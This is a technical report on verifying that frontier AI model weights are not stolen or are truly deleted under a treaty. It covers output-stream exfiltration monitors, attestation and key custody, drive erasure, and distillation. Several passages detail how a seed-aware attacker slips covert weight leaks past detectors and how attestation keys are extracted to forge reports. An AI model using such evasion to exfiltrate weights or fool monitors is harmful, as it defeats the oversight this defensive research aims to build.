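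The paper gives two different figures for the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the system wrongly flags. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. At 1%, about 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false flag, but at 0.01% only about 5% would. The charts show the rate in percent, so the abstract may be missing a percent sign.

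### Combining evidence from many answers

Even a very low false-positive rate produces false alarms if the system checks enough text. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested what happens when the 2025 detector raises an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous. The earlier work had not specified how to combine flags, so they added this rule themselves. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both studies and the research on text compression.

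The single-alarm rule failed. On four models, it raised an alarm in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. It never raised an alarm when an attacker who did not know the seed was hiding data. It often raised one when the attacker knew the seed, but the operator could not distinguish these alarms from the ones raised by honest traffic.

These false alarms also help settle which of the two published false-positive rates is right. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rule raised a false alarm in 98.4% of honest streams, which implies that about four of the 250 honest test answers contained a flagged token. The 250 answers had 52,367 tokens in total, so if each of the four had one false flag, the rate was about 0.008%, close to the smaller published figure.

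Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that accumulates weak evidence instead. It checks whether an answer contains a token that differs from the recomputed one at a position where the right choice was not close, because rounding rarely explains such a difference. It uses seven definitions of "not close", from lenient to strict. For each, it estimates from honest traffic an upper limit q on how often such answers occur. Its evidence starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the evidence by

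1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a token and 0 if not. The number λ determines how strongly the monitor reacts, and it sets λ before it sees the answer.

For example, if q is 5% and λ is 10, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 10.5 and any other answer halves it. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of its seven evidence values reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they set a limit q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

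The table shows the share of attack streams that the monitor detected within 250 answers and the amount of hidden data the attacker sent, in bits per token.

| Model | Attacker without the seed | With the seed, slow | With the seed, medium | With the seed, fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% at 0.105 | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% at 0.159 | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 1.7% at 0.046 |
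| Qwen3-32B | 100% at 0.183 | 5.6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% at 0.120 | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor caught attackers who lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms. On OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, it almost completely missed attackers who had the seed. Both are mixture-of-experts models, like DeepSeek V4 Pro. In these tests, their honest answers differed from the recomputed ones three to four times as often as those of the other two models, which made tampering harder to distinguish. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is responsible.

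The undetected leaks are slow but not negligible. A terabyte of text is about 500 billion tokens, so at 0.030 bits per token an attacker who controlled a terabyte of output a day could remove 1.9 gigabytes daily. Removing the one-terabyte model would take about 17 months, or 33 days with 16-fold compression. A 256-bit decryption key is a much easier target because it would fit in about thirty answers at the same rate, and a thief who already had an encrypted backup would need nothing else. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not stop the theft of small secrets.

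A larger sample of honest answers would probably make the monitor more sensitive. The researchers set the limits q from 125 answers per model. With so few, even a kind of difference that never occurred in the sample gets a limit of 5.6%, and an attack that causes it less often than that leaves no lasting evidence. With 12,500 answers, the limit would be about 0.06%. But real traffic may be harder to monitor. The test server handled one request at a time, whereas a busy server handles many together, which often causes rounding differences. All the streams for each setting also came from repeatedly sampling the same 250 answers.

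### What a traffic log can prove

A traffic log gives an upper limit on how much data has left. If the total since the meter was installed is smaller than the smallest usable copy of the weights, no complete copy has left over that cable in that time. A training cluster with no outside users could meet this condition for some time. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, it would have sent at most 60 gigabytes after sixty days, less than the 62.5 gigabytes of the compressed model. The rival could check this without reading the data, but it would need to know how small a usable copy can be, and nobody has established a minimum for frontier models.

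This assurance lasts only until the site has sent more data than the uncompressed model contains, after which the totals alone can't rule out a transfer. A site that sends 1 terabyte a day reaches that point within a day. If inference verification limited the leak to 0.5% of the outgoing data, the assurance would last 200 days. This may be enough for a company, because Rinberg and colleagues reason that a model stolen over months or years could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. Under a treaty that halts development, the model would stay near the frontier for much longer, so a state could leak it slowly while staying under the cap every day.

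A log covers only traffic on metered cables after the meters are installed, so it can't show what left earlier or what somebody carried out on a drive. It is also no evidence of deletion, because a copy that stays in the building creates no outgoing traffic.

When the operator is the suspect, the evidence depends on equipment the suspect could control. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the logs are complete, that the checking server can be trusted and that nobody steals hardware. In the running example, the state would be responsible for all three. The checking server also needs the weights to recompute the answers, so the rival can't run it in its own country unless the state hands over the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor has to be trained during a period when the server is known to send only legitimate traffic. If the state cheated during that period, the monitor would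 treat the illicit traffic as normal.

Counting bytes requires less trust than checking answers. Redwood Research proposes using optical splitters to copy the signal to several independent meters, some built from unusual hardware to avoid shared backdoors. Under a treaty, each side could supply its own meter. A meter that only shows a total on an attached screen needs no internet connection, which should reassure a state that fears the rival's meter is spying on it. The parties could also choose a cable that physically can't carry data faster than the agreed rate, which would limit the damage from a faulty meter.

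The rival would still have to confirm there is no second cable. Greenblatt's list of remaining risks includes staff who smuggle out storage devices, holes drilled through the walls, and a small robot hidden in the building during construction that later digs its way out with the data.

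## Sealed hardware, attestation and custody of keys

A smuggled drive that holds only encrypted weights is useless without the key, so protecting the weights means protecting the key. A 256-bit key is short enough for an engineer to write on a scrap of paper as 64 letters and digits. In the running example, the state itself is the suspect, so encryption protects the weights only if nobody, including the state, ever sees the key. Chip makers already sell processors designed to hide keys from the processors' owners, and several proposals for verifying AI agreements depend on such processors.

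### From encrypted file to running model

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor built to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Intel and AMD offer one in their server processors, and NVIDIA offers a version for its AI chips called Confidential Computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel's and NVIDIA's versions work together. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never receives, and the chips encrypt the data they send each other.

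Suppose the state stores its weights in encrypted form, and a key service (a small computer that both sides have inspected) holds the key. Running the model on a server then takes six steps:

1. The server starts, and its processor computes a hash of the program as it loads. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The program, now inside the protected area, makes a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it.
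3. The key service sends a random number. The processor puts this number, the measurement and the public key into a report, and signs it with a key that derives from a secret built into the chip. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
4. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the random number against the one it sent. It also looks for the measurement on a list of programs that both sides have approved.
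5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights key with the program's public key and sends it over.
6. The program decrypts first the key and then the weights, all inside the protected area, and checks that the weights have the agreed hash.

The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. Someone who intercepts the encrypted key can't decrypt it without the private key.

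The sequence depends on what the approved program does. If the program includes a command that writes the weights to a disk, the owner can use that command and the attestation will still be genuine. Harack and colleagues therefore want both sides to review the code before it runs, which the technology allows while each side hides its own data. Every software update changes the measurement, so the two sides would have to repeat the review for each update.

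### What an attestation proves

If the chip's secrets are safe, a valid attestation proves that a particular program has just loaded a particular file on a particular chip. It leaves open questions about the program, the file, the chip and the timing.

| What it proves | How | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This program | The measurement matches the approved list | Whether the program has a flaw that the owner can exploit |
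| This file | The program checks the hash of the weights | Whether anyone has another copy |
| This chip | Only this chip has the signing key | Where the chip is, and who has had access to it |
| Now | The report contains the new random number | What the chip did before, and what it will do next |

A state with a drive in an official's safe could produce exactly the same attestations as a state without one.

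### Registries and ledgers

Harack and colleagues sketch two records that would add to what inspectors learn from single attestations. A model registry is a database that lists, for each model, its hash, its maker, the tests it has undergone and the computing used to make it, including the computing used for any earlier models it builds on. A tenancy ledger, stored on the chip, lists the hash of every model loaded there and the time it was loaded. Inspectors could read the ledger on site or request it remotely.

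Together, the two records would expose an altered copy, because inspectors would check the ledger for any hash missing from the registry. To run its hidden model undetected, the state would have to use undeclared chips or falsify the ledger. A copy that nobody runs would leave no entry in the ledger.

It is unclear whether anything other than the chip's signing key could secure the ledger. Harack and colleagues suggest a test that would still work if the state had extracted that key. The rival would send the chip a random puzzle that only a chip with the declared weights in memory could solve, and allow it about 50 milliseconds to answer. A chip holding a different model would have to load the declared one first. If the one-terabyte model runs on eight chips, each would need 12.5 seconds to load its 125 gigabytes at the 10 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for protected transfers.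 The rival would challenge all the declared chips at once, so that no chip could answer for another, and a neutral data centre with its own copy of the model would check the answers later. The parties would have to guard that copy too, and how to design a suitable puzzle is still an open problem.

### Splitting the key

If one side ran the key service alone, that side would have the key. The parties can avoid this by splitting the key into shares, so that rebuilding it requires an agreed number of holders, such as any three of five.

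The usual method hides the key in a curve. As a toy example, let the key be 7, and replace every result with its remainder after division by 11. The parties pick two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and form

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The key is f(0), and the holders receive f(1) to f(5).

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 1 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can find f(0). For the first three the formula is

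f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26,

and adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Two holders learn nothing. Holders 1 and 2 know their own shares, but a key of 0 would fit if holder 3 had 5, a key of 1 would fit if holder 3 had 6, and so on through all eleven possible keys. Real systems do the same arithmetic with a prime number of about 256 bits or more.

The security of a split key depends on who holds the shares as well as on the mathematics. Suppose the state, its rival and three neutral countries hold one share each, and any three shares can rebuild the key. The state could then rebuild it with the help of any two neutral countries, without the rival knowing. If each neutral country had a 10% chance of secretly helping, independently of the others, the chance that at least two would help would be 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The three neutral countries could also rebuild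 the key without the state or its rival.

Two rivals will probably each want a veto, which means two holders who must both agree. Each side picks a random string of 256 bits, A or B, and the key is

K = A ⊕ B,

where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. Someone who has only A knows nothing about K, because every possible K corresponds to some B.

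A veto makes the key easier to lose. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share, the key is lost about 10% of the time when two holders are both needed, but only about 0.1% of the time when any three of five are enough. The rival could also withhold its share during a dispute and shut off a model that the state's economy might depend on. The advantage of a veto is that the rival could make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying its share, without finding the copies.

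If the holders combine their key shares on one of the state's laptops, the state has the key from then on. Each holder should instead check the server's attestation with its own equipment and encrypt its share with the program's public key, so that the shares are combined only inside the protected area.

### Protection from the first checkpoint

Suppose the state trains its model on ordinary servers, encrypts the weights on 1 June with a key it shares with the rival, and deletes the unencrypted files. The rival can veto the decryption of any copy of the encrypted file, but it can't block the use of an unencrypted copy that somebody made in May.

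The scheme therefore supports a claim of non-transfer only if the weights have never existed unencrypted outside the protected area. The program would have to create the random starting weights inside it, and the hardware would have to encrypt each checkpoint before it reached a disk. Fine-tuning, compression, testing and serving would also have to take place inside. After one unprotected step, such as an engineer quantizing the model on a workstation, the scheme could never again support the claim.

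Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would encrypt outgoing weights with one key from each side but let ordinary answers to users through. The hardware would need a reliable way to tell weights from answers. For large models, the researchers expect this to work better for a whole group of chips than for each chip separately. They also warn that the method can't stop someone from extracting a model's abilities through its answers.

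In their version, the encrypted model goes to a neutral data centre for tests, and the rival hands over its key if the model passes. The state has a strong reason to cooperate, because it has already paid for the training and can't use the model until it gets that key. But once the state has the key, it can decrypt the weights and copy them freely. To preserve the evidence of non-transfer, the rival would have to keep its key and release it only to attested chips, for as long as the state used the model.

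### Measured costs

Protection of this kind used to be slow, and two sets of tests from 2026 measured its current effect on speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a publisher of attestation software, tested NVIDIA's B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of a single chip from the previous generation.

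| Task | Chips | Speed lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| Serving the same model, well configured | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Serving with unsuitable software settings | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Serving Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15.0% |
| Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report the H100 losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the protected speed instead of the normal one.

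The B200s calculated just as fast with protection on, and the extra time went into communication. Sending the GPU one task took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A test program that sent about 181 tasks for each step of text generation took 2.41 times as long with protection on, and the added delay per task accounts for about 60% of the slowdown. When the program recorded all the tasks in advance and sent them as one batch, it took only 1.04 times as long. Better software can therefore avoid many of the large losses.

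Training matters most for a claim of non-transfer, but it has the thinnest evidence. A loss of 10% to 13% would lengthen a ninety-day run by roughly ten days to two weeks. But Asad and Grunseid trained on eight chips in one machine and did not measure traffic between machines, whereas a frontier run may use tens of thousands of chips. Their engineers also had to work without some of their usual tools, because NVIDIA disables detailed timing and profiling in protected mode to prevent leaks.

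These experiments measured speed and did not test whether the protection holds. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, was switched off in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### Attacks on protected processors

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that in some cases the researchers recovered the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. With such a key, they could run AI programs without any protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that the researchers forged an attestation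 report with nonsensical measurements and that it passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text, which lets an observer spot patterns. *TEE Anchor (2026)*, a proposal for making such attacks harder, says that another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, has the same root cause and that fixing it requires new hardware. An earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted such attacks because it varied the encryption with each write to memory.

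Attacks on attestation hardware don't always require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* reports a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys.

In the running example, the state could take one of its own servers into a laboratory, extract the attestation key and use it to answer the key service from an unprotected computer. The service would receive a valid report and release the weights key, and the state could then decrypt the model. The state needs to succeed only once. If it has 10,000 registered servers and inspectors examine 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of picking the one it opened.

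Intel and AMD reply that they did not design the protection to withstand physical attacks, and neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* notes that servers in a well-guarded data centre are harder to attack physically, and proposes that the organisation running a machine should vouch for it. That may reassure a customer who trusts a cloud company's guards, but an inspector checking what a company has done with model weights would be relying on guards who work for that company.

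### Enclosures that react to tampering

One response is to make the chip harder to reach. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* proposes sealing one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would control everything that goes in or out and could encrypt and sign it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* considers enclosures for anything from a single chip to a rack or more. It distinguishes tamper-evident enclosures, which show afterwards that somebody opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which disable the chip when somebody tries to open them.

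A rival that wants to prevent a transfer needs tamper-responsive hardware, because by the time an inspector finds a broken seal, the weights may be in another country. Tamper-evident seals could still deter a state that fears discovery. Harack and colleagues propose adding cryptographic challenges every few seconds, so that the rival would notice if someone took a chip offline to work on it. But if the state had already copied the chip's secret, another machine could answer in its place.

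Harack and colleagues also suggest tying a model to a single device, though they call the idea speculative. The device would derive its private key from tiny irregularities in the material of its enclosure, and even a slight change to the material would destroy the key. The device would encrypt the model with this key as the model loaded, then blow internal fuses so that nobody could install a different one. A thief who copied the device's storage would have a file that no other machine could read. But the factory that loads the model would need a usable copy, and ordinary wear might deform the enclosure enough to ruin the key.

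None of this is ready for a data centre. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)*, engineers have not yet tested existing anti-tamper methods extensively on the chips used for AI training. These chips produce a lot of heat, which the enclosure has to release without leaving an opening for tampering. They also fail often, and an inspector would need to be present when a technician opened an enclosure to replace one. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of the design could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years.

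### Hardware that each side checks for itself

Even with a perfect enclosure, the chip's manufacturer, or a government that can compel it, might keep a copy of the chip's built-in secrets or add a hidden weakness. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image all the transistors of an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical, so taking apart a dozen samples reveals little about the rest. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left no extra circuitry for an inspector to find.

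Cankaya therefore proposes a system without any chip that both sides must trust. Each side would bring its own computers to the state's data centre. A splitter made of fused glass fibres, simple enough to check under a microscope, would give both computers the same data. To audit the model's work, both computers would repeat a sample of its calculations, and a result would leave the building only if their answers matched. The state could see everything the rival's computer sent out. It would also retransmit each message through its own equipment, to remove any signal hidden in the timing or the light.

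The rival's computer could still deliberately give a wrong answer to block a result, which would leak one bit. The parties would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Cankaya wants to add all this to existing data centres for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has yet built the complete system. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both built-in chip features and external monitoring devices until research advances substantially.

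The design would give the rival a hash of everything that crosses the monitored cables, and an agreement could also require a hash of every checkpoint. The rival could use these hashes to check which models the declared servers had run. But the design would not prevent the state that owns the weights from accessing them, because that state would hold them unencrypted throughout.

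## Tests of erasing storage media and encryption keys

In the running example, the state has to destroy its declared copies in front of a rival who doubts that the drives are empty. Companies that dispose of old computers have a milder version of this problem. Engineers have written standards for it, and researchers have tested how well drives erase themselves. But the standards were written for owners who want the data gone. The state may want to keep the weights, and it could do so with a drive that looks empty during the inspection but still holds them.

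### Why deleted data stays on a drive

A file system keeps an index of where each file's data is stored. Deleting a file normally removes its entry from the index and marks the space as free, which takes almost no time even for a terabyte of weights. The data stays there until the computer overwrites it.

A computer can usually overwrite old data directly on a magnetic hard disk, but not on flash memory, which memory cards and solid-state drives use. Flash memory consists of pages grouped into blocks. The drive writes one page at a time but can erase only a whole block, and it has to erase a page before writing to it again. So when the computer overwrites a file, the drive's controller (a small built-in computer) puts the new data on an empty page, updates its internal map and leaves the old data where it was.

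Routine maintenance leaves more remnants. Each erasure wears a block slightly, so the controller spreads erasures across all the blocks, a practice called wear levelling. It also copies the pages still in use from several blocks into a fresh one, and the originals remain until it erases them. The operating system can send a TRIM command to identify data it no longer needs. But according to Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, manufacturers design drives to carry out the resulting erasures infrequently, to save power and limit wear. They conclude that an earlier version of a deleted or updated file very probably survives in at least one block, which is inaccessible to an ordinary user but accessible to someone who has taken over the controller.

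Drives also contain more memory than the user can address. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which only 900 are addressable. The other 124 gigabytes could hold the running example's model at 1.15 bits per parameter.

### Clear, purge and destroy

SP 800-88, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, is NIST's standard guide to media sanitization, which means making the data on a storage device unrecoverable. The current revision, from September 2025, replaced one from 2014. The table follows the July 2025 public draft, and the final text kept the same three grades.

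| Grade | What the operator does | Whom it should defeat | The drive afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Overwrites all the space the computer can address, or resets the device | Someone using the drive's ordinary connection | Usable |
| Purge | Uses special commands to overwrite the drive, erase its blocks or destroy its encryption key | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Usually still usable |
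| Destroy | Disintegrates, burns, melts, pulverises or shreds the drive | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Unusable |

Operators used to overwrite hard disks as many as 39 times, but the draft of NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 says this adds very little protection. The final text says that degaussing, which exposes a disk to a strong magnetic field, "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique" (quoted in Connolly, *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*). Degaussing a flash drive may break it but leave the data intact.

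The guide also advises against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much data in a small area. A 2-terabyte microSD card averages about 12 gigabytes per square millimetre, so a fragment 2 millimetres square could contain 48 gigabytes. The fragment would hold only scattered parts of the model, and reading it would require a laboratory and might be impossible. Inspectors should still insist that drives be destroyed in a furnace.

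Cryptographic erase, in which the operator destroys the key to encrypted data, counts as a purge technique. SNIA, a storage industry association, says it typically takes a few seconds. For cloud storage, where the customer can't get at the physical drives, it may be the only option. Chandramouli and Hibbard attach several conditions:

- The drive encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it. If encryption started later, or nobody knows when it started, the operator should not rely on this method.
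- The operator knows where the keys are and can erase every copy.
- If anyone has backed up a key or given it to a third party for safekeeping, the operator has a high level of confidence in how those copies were stored and managed.

The encryption must also have a strength of at least 128 bits, according to BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software. Connolly reports a further caution that future computers might break the encryption while the data is still sensitive. Model weights could stay sensitive for that long under a long halt to AI development. With a 256-bit key, though, the best known general quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps, so a hidden copy of the key is a much more realistic danger.

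### What IEEE 2883 adds

The 2014 guide contained instructions for particular kinds of device. NIST has now removed them, except those for cryptographic erase, and refers readers to IEEE 2883, specifications from the National Security Agency or another standard that their organisation has approved.

IEEE 2883, an engineering standard from 2022, sets erasure techniques for each type of storage and connection (Hatfield 2022, *IEEE 2883 Standard*). It sets requirements rather than just recommendations. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, points out that a claim of compliance is meaningless if a standard only makes recommendations. For physical destruction, IEEE 2883 specifies disintegrating, incinerating or melting the storage media. A purge must cover the main storage, caches and other internal memory, and the drive must block reads and writes until the purge has succeeded.

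Checking that the erasure worked is difficult. Erasing the blocks or the key can invalidate the codes that a drive uses to correct errors, so that later attempts to read it all fail. An inspector then can't tell an empty drive from one that still holds data but doesn't return it. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) describes a newer feature for one common type of drive that lets the inspector read the memory despite these errors. But the drive may return different data each time someone reads the same location, because manufacturers don't want to reveal how reliable their memory is.

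The inspector would also be reading the drive through its controller, which the state owns. If the state's engineers had rewritten the controller's software, the drive could report a successful purge and return random data while keeping the weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that built-in erase commands require trust in the vendor, and they see no need to sample a drive's contents after erasure unless the organisation requires it. That is reasonable for a company erasing its own drives, but a rival inspecting them would have to bypass the controller and read the chips directly.

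### What laboratories found on erased drives

*Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested whether erasure methods remove data from a drive's memory chips. The researchers filled drives with recognisable patterns, ran an erasure method, then took the drives apart and read the chips with their own equipment. Eight of the twelve solid-state drives reported support for the standard built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the result. Only four of the other seven erased reliably.

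The command failed on three of the seven drives that could be checked. Two had a fault that made the command fail under some conditions, and they correctly reported the failure. The third reported success, but all its data was intact and a computer could still open its files.

Overwriting a whole solid-state drive twice usually erased it, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after twenty passes. Overwriting single files was much less effective. Every method tested left between 4% and 75% of the file on the drive. A state that "securely deleted" the weights file and kept using the drive could therefore retain much of the model, perhaps unintentionally.

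Seven drives are too few to establish a general failure rate, and manufacturers have redesigned their products since. Later work found different weaknesses. "Scrubbing" is meant to remove data by pushing the charge in each memory cell above a certain level, without erasing the block. Ahn and Lee report that Hasan and a colleague showed in 2020 that an attacker could partly recover scrubbed data. Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Lost Data*, examined 614 cheap USB drives sold as new and recovered other people's data from 75 of them, because manufacturers had reused old chips without properly erasing them.

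Ahn and Lee propose verifying an erasure by comparing the memory with the original data bit by bit. The erasure passes only if more bits differ than the drive's error correction could repair. For model weights the threshold would probably have to be stricter, because a model can tolerate some damage that would ruin an encrypted archive. The inspector would also need the original weights, which the state won't hand over.

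Drives that encrypt everything they store should avoid the problem of remnants if the encryption works. Meijer and van Gastel (2019), in *Self-Encrypting Deception*, reverse-engineered the software of several popular models made between 2014 and 2018. On many of them, they could recover all the data without the password. In some cases, the key did not depend on the password. On one Samsung model, wear levelling, which can preserve deleted files, could also leave an old copy of the key behind after the user changed the password. Earlier research found that some Western Digital external drives generated keys weak enough to guess, so destroying those keys would achieve little.

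### Morgan Stanley's lost drives

Good erasure equipment doesn't help if a drive never reaches it. In 2022 Morgan Stanley's wealth-management arm agreed to pay $35 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that it had failed to protect the data of about 15 million customers. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

According to the SEC, the firm had hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to retire thousands of hard drives and servers. The movers sold thousands of the devices to another company, and some turned up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The firm learned of this in 2017, when a man in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives wrote that he could read its data. It recovered some of the devices, but not the vast majority.

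In a separate programme to replace servers in branch offices, the firm compared its records with its equipment and found 42 servers missing. These machines could encrypt their data, but for years nobody had switched the feature on. Even if the firm had turned it on just before disposal, destroying the keys would have left the older, unencrypted data readable.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each device, listing its serial number, the method and tool used, and the people who checked the result. They warn that if an organisation loses track of other devices, these certificates show only that it sanitized the devices they list. Morgan Stanley had no reason to want its customers' data on an auction site, but a state bound by a deletion treaty might lose a server on purpose, and its records could look the same as if the loss were accidental.

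### Crypto-shredding

Deleting data by destroying its key is also called crypto-shredding. Applied to model weights, it takes four steps:

1. A chip generates a random 256-bit key, K.
2. The hardware encrypts the weights W before they reach any drive, so the drives store only C = E(K, W), where E is the encryption function.
3. The state copies C to as many sites and backups as it likes. All these copies depend on K.
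4. To delete the model, the state destroys every copy of K. The drives still hold C, but nobody can read it.

There are about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years on average to find the right one. Erasing the key also makes any forgotten backups encrypted with it unreadable.

Real systems often encrypt K with a second key, and the operator destroys only the second key. This works unless somebody saved an unencrypted copy of K. Suhler describes a design that gives each person's files their own key and keeps the keys in a central device. To erase one person's files, the operator deletes that person's key. Suhler asks how anyone could prove that all copies of the key are gone, and leaves the question open.

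Copies of a key are even harder for the rival to rule out than copies of the model. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, about 31 billion times smaller than the one-terabyte model. Anyone can write it as 24 words from a standard list of 2,048. An official could memorise those 24 words, and no search would find that copy. If the state has also kept an encrypted backup, it can destroy its key devices in public and still use the memorised key to recover the model.

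Crypto-shredding is convincing only if the key was generated inside hardware that can't export it in readable form, and if nobody ever had an unencrypted copy of the weights. Ordinary operators avoid such hardware because one broken chip could make the model unrecoverable. The state could back up the key by encrypting it for a second sealed device, but inspectors would then have to account for that device too. They would also have to account for every server that received the key.

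### A witnessed deletion

If the state has followed the joint key custody procedure described earlier, each side holds half of the key and only sealed hardware has ever combined the halves. The best deletion these methods allow would then go as follows.

1. The state hands over a list of every drive, server and key device that has held the weights or the key, with serial numbers. Inspectors arrive at all the sites at the same hour, disconnect the outside links and search everyone who leaves, so that nobody can move a drive from one site to another.
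2. They compare the list with purchase records, access logs and the equipment in the racks. They also record each drive's own count of how much data it has read. A total far above what the logs explain could mean that somebody made an unrecorded copy.
3. Sealed hardware decrypts each copy and checks its hash. To confirm that the hash belongs to the real model and not a decoy, the inspectors run that file on questions of their own and compare its answers with those of the public service.
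4. Each side destroys its half of the key. The inspectors watch the state erase its key devices and melt them.
5. The state purges every listed drive. The inspectors restart the servers and fill their memory with random data, using a proof of secure erasure.
6. Workers feed the drives into a furnace or disintegrator on the site. An inspector from each side reads every serial number as the drive goes in.
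7. Both sides sign a certificate for each device and compare the total with the list.

If the state wants to keep some expensive drives, the inspectors could first pick a random sample, fill it with their own random data, erase it and read the chips directly, as Wei and colleagues did. If a tenth of the drives failed to erase, a sample of 29 would reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time. Rigged software could not easily distinguish the test data from encrypted weights, since both look random. But it might still respond to a secret signal that the state sends only during the real deletion, so melting the drives is safer.

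At the end, the inspector knows that:

- the listed devices no longer exist, apart from any that the state kept and purged;
- the copies on them matched the agreed hash, and that file behaved like the declared model;
- the rival's half of the key is gone, because the rival destroyed it;
- any encrypted copy that needs this key is unreadable, even if it was never on the list, provided that the sealed hardware never leaked the key or the weights.

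The last point matters much less if the state trained its model on ordinary servers, because unencrypted copies can be read without the key. The drive in the official's safe holds such a copy, and it won't go into the furnace because it isn't on the list.

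## Experiments on reproducing a model and on recognising copies

A state that has destroyed every copy of its weights may still recover much of the model, by training a new model on answers it saved or by repeating the original training run. If it kept a copy, a rival may later find a suspicious model and want to know whether it descends from the supposedly deleted one. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, mostly for companies that worry about competitors.

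### Training on another model's answers

Distillation takes four steps:

1. The developer collects a large set of questions.
2. It puts them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers. For maths and programming, software can often do the checking.
4. It trains another model, the student, to predict the saved answers one token at a time.

In the last step, the student's loss for each token is −log q(t), where q(t) is the probability it gave to the token t that the teacher chose. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can save more than the text. They can record the teacher's probability p(t) for every possible token and train the student on

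−Σ p(t) log q(t),

which teaches it how likely the teacher found each alternative. The state in the running example holds the weights until the day of deletion, so it can save these probabilities along with all of the model's reasoning. An outside company that pays for access usually sees much less, so experiments by outsiders probably understate what an owner could preserve.

A student usually has some ability before distillation. A fair measure of the gain is therefore the share of the gap that it closed:

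(student's score after − score before) ÷ (teacher's score − student's score before).

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applies this measure to a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise text. The student closed 92% of the gap in summary length, but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the original text.

### How much ability students recovered

DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 model is close to the case of a state distilling its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The table gives the scores of R1 and two of these smaller models.

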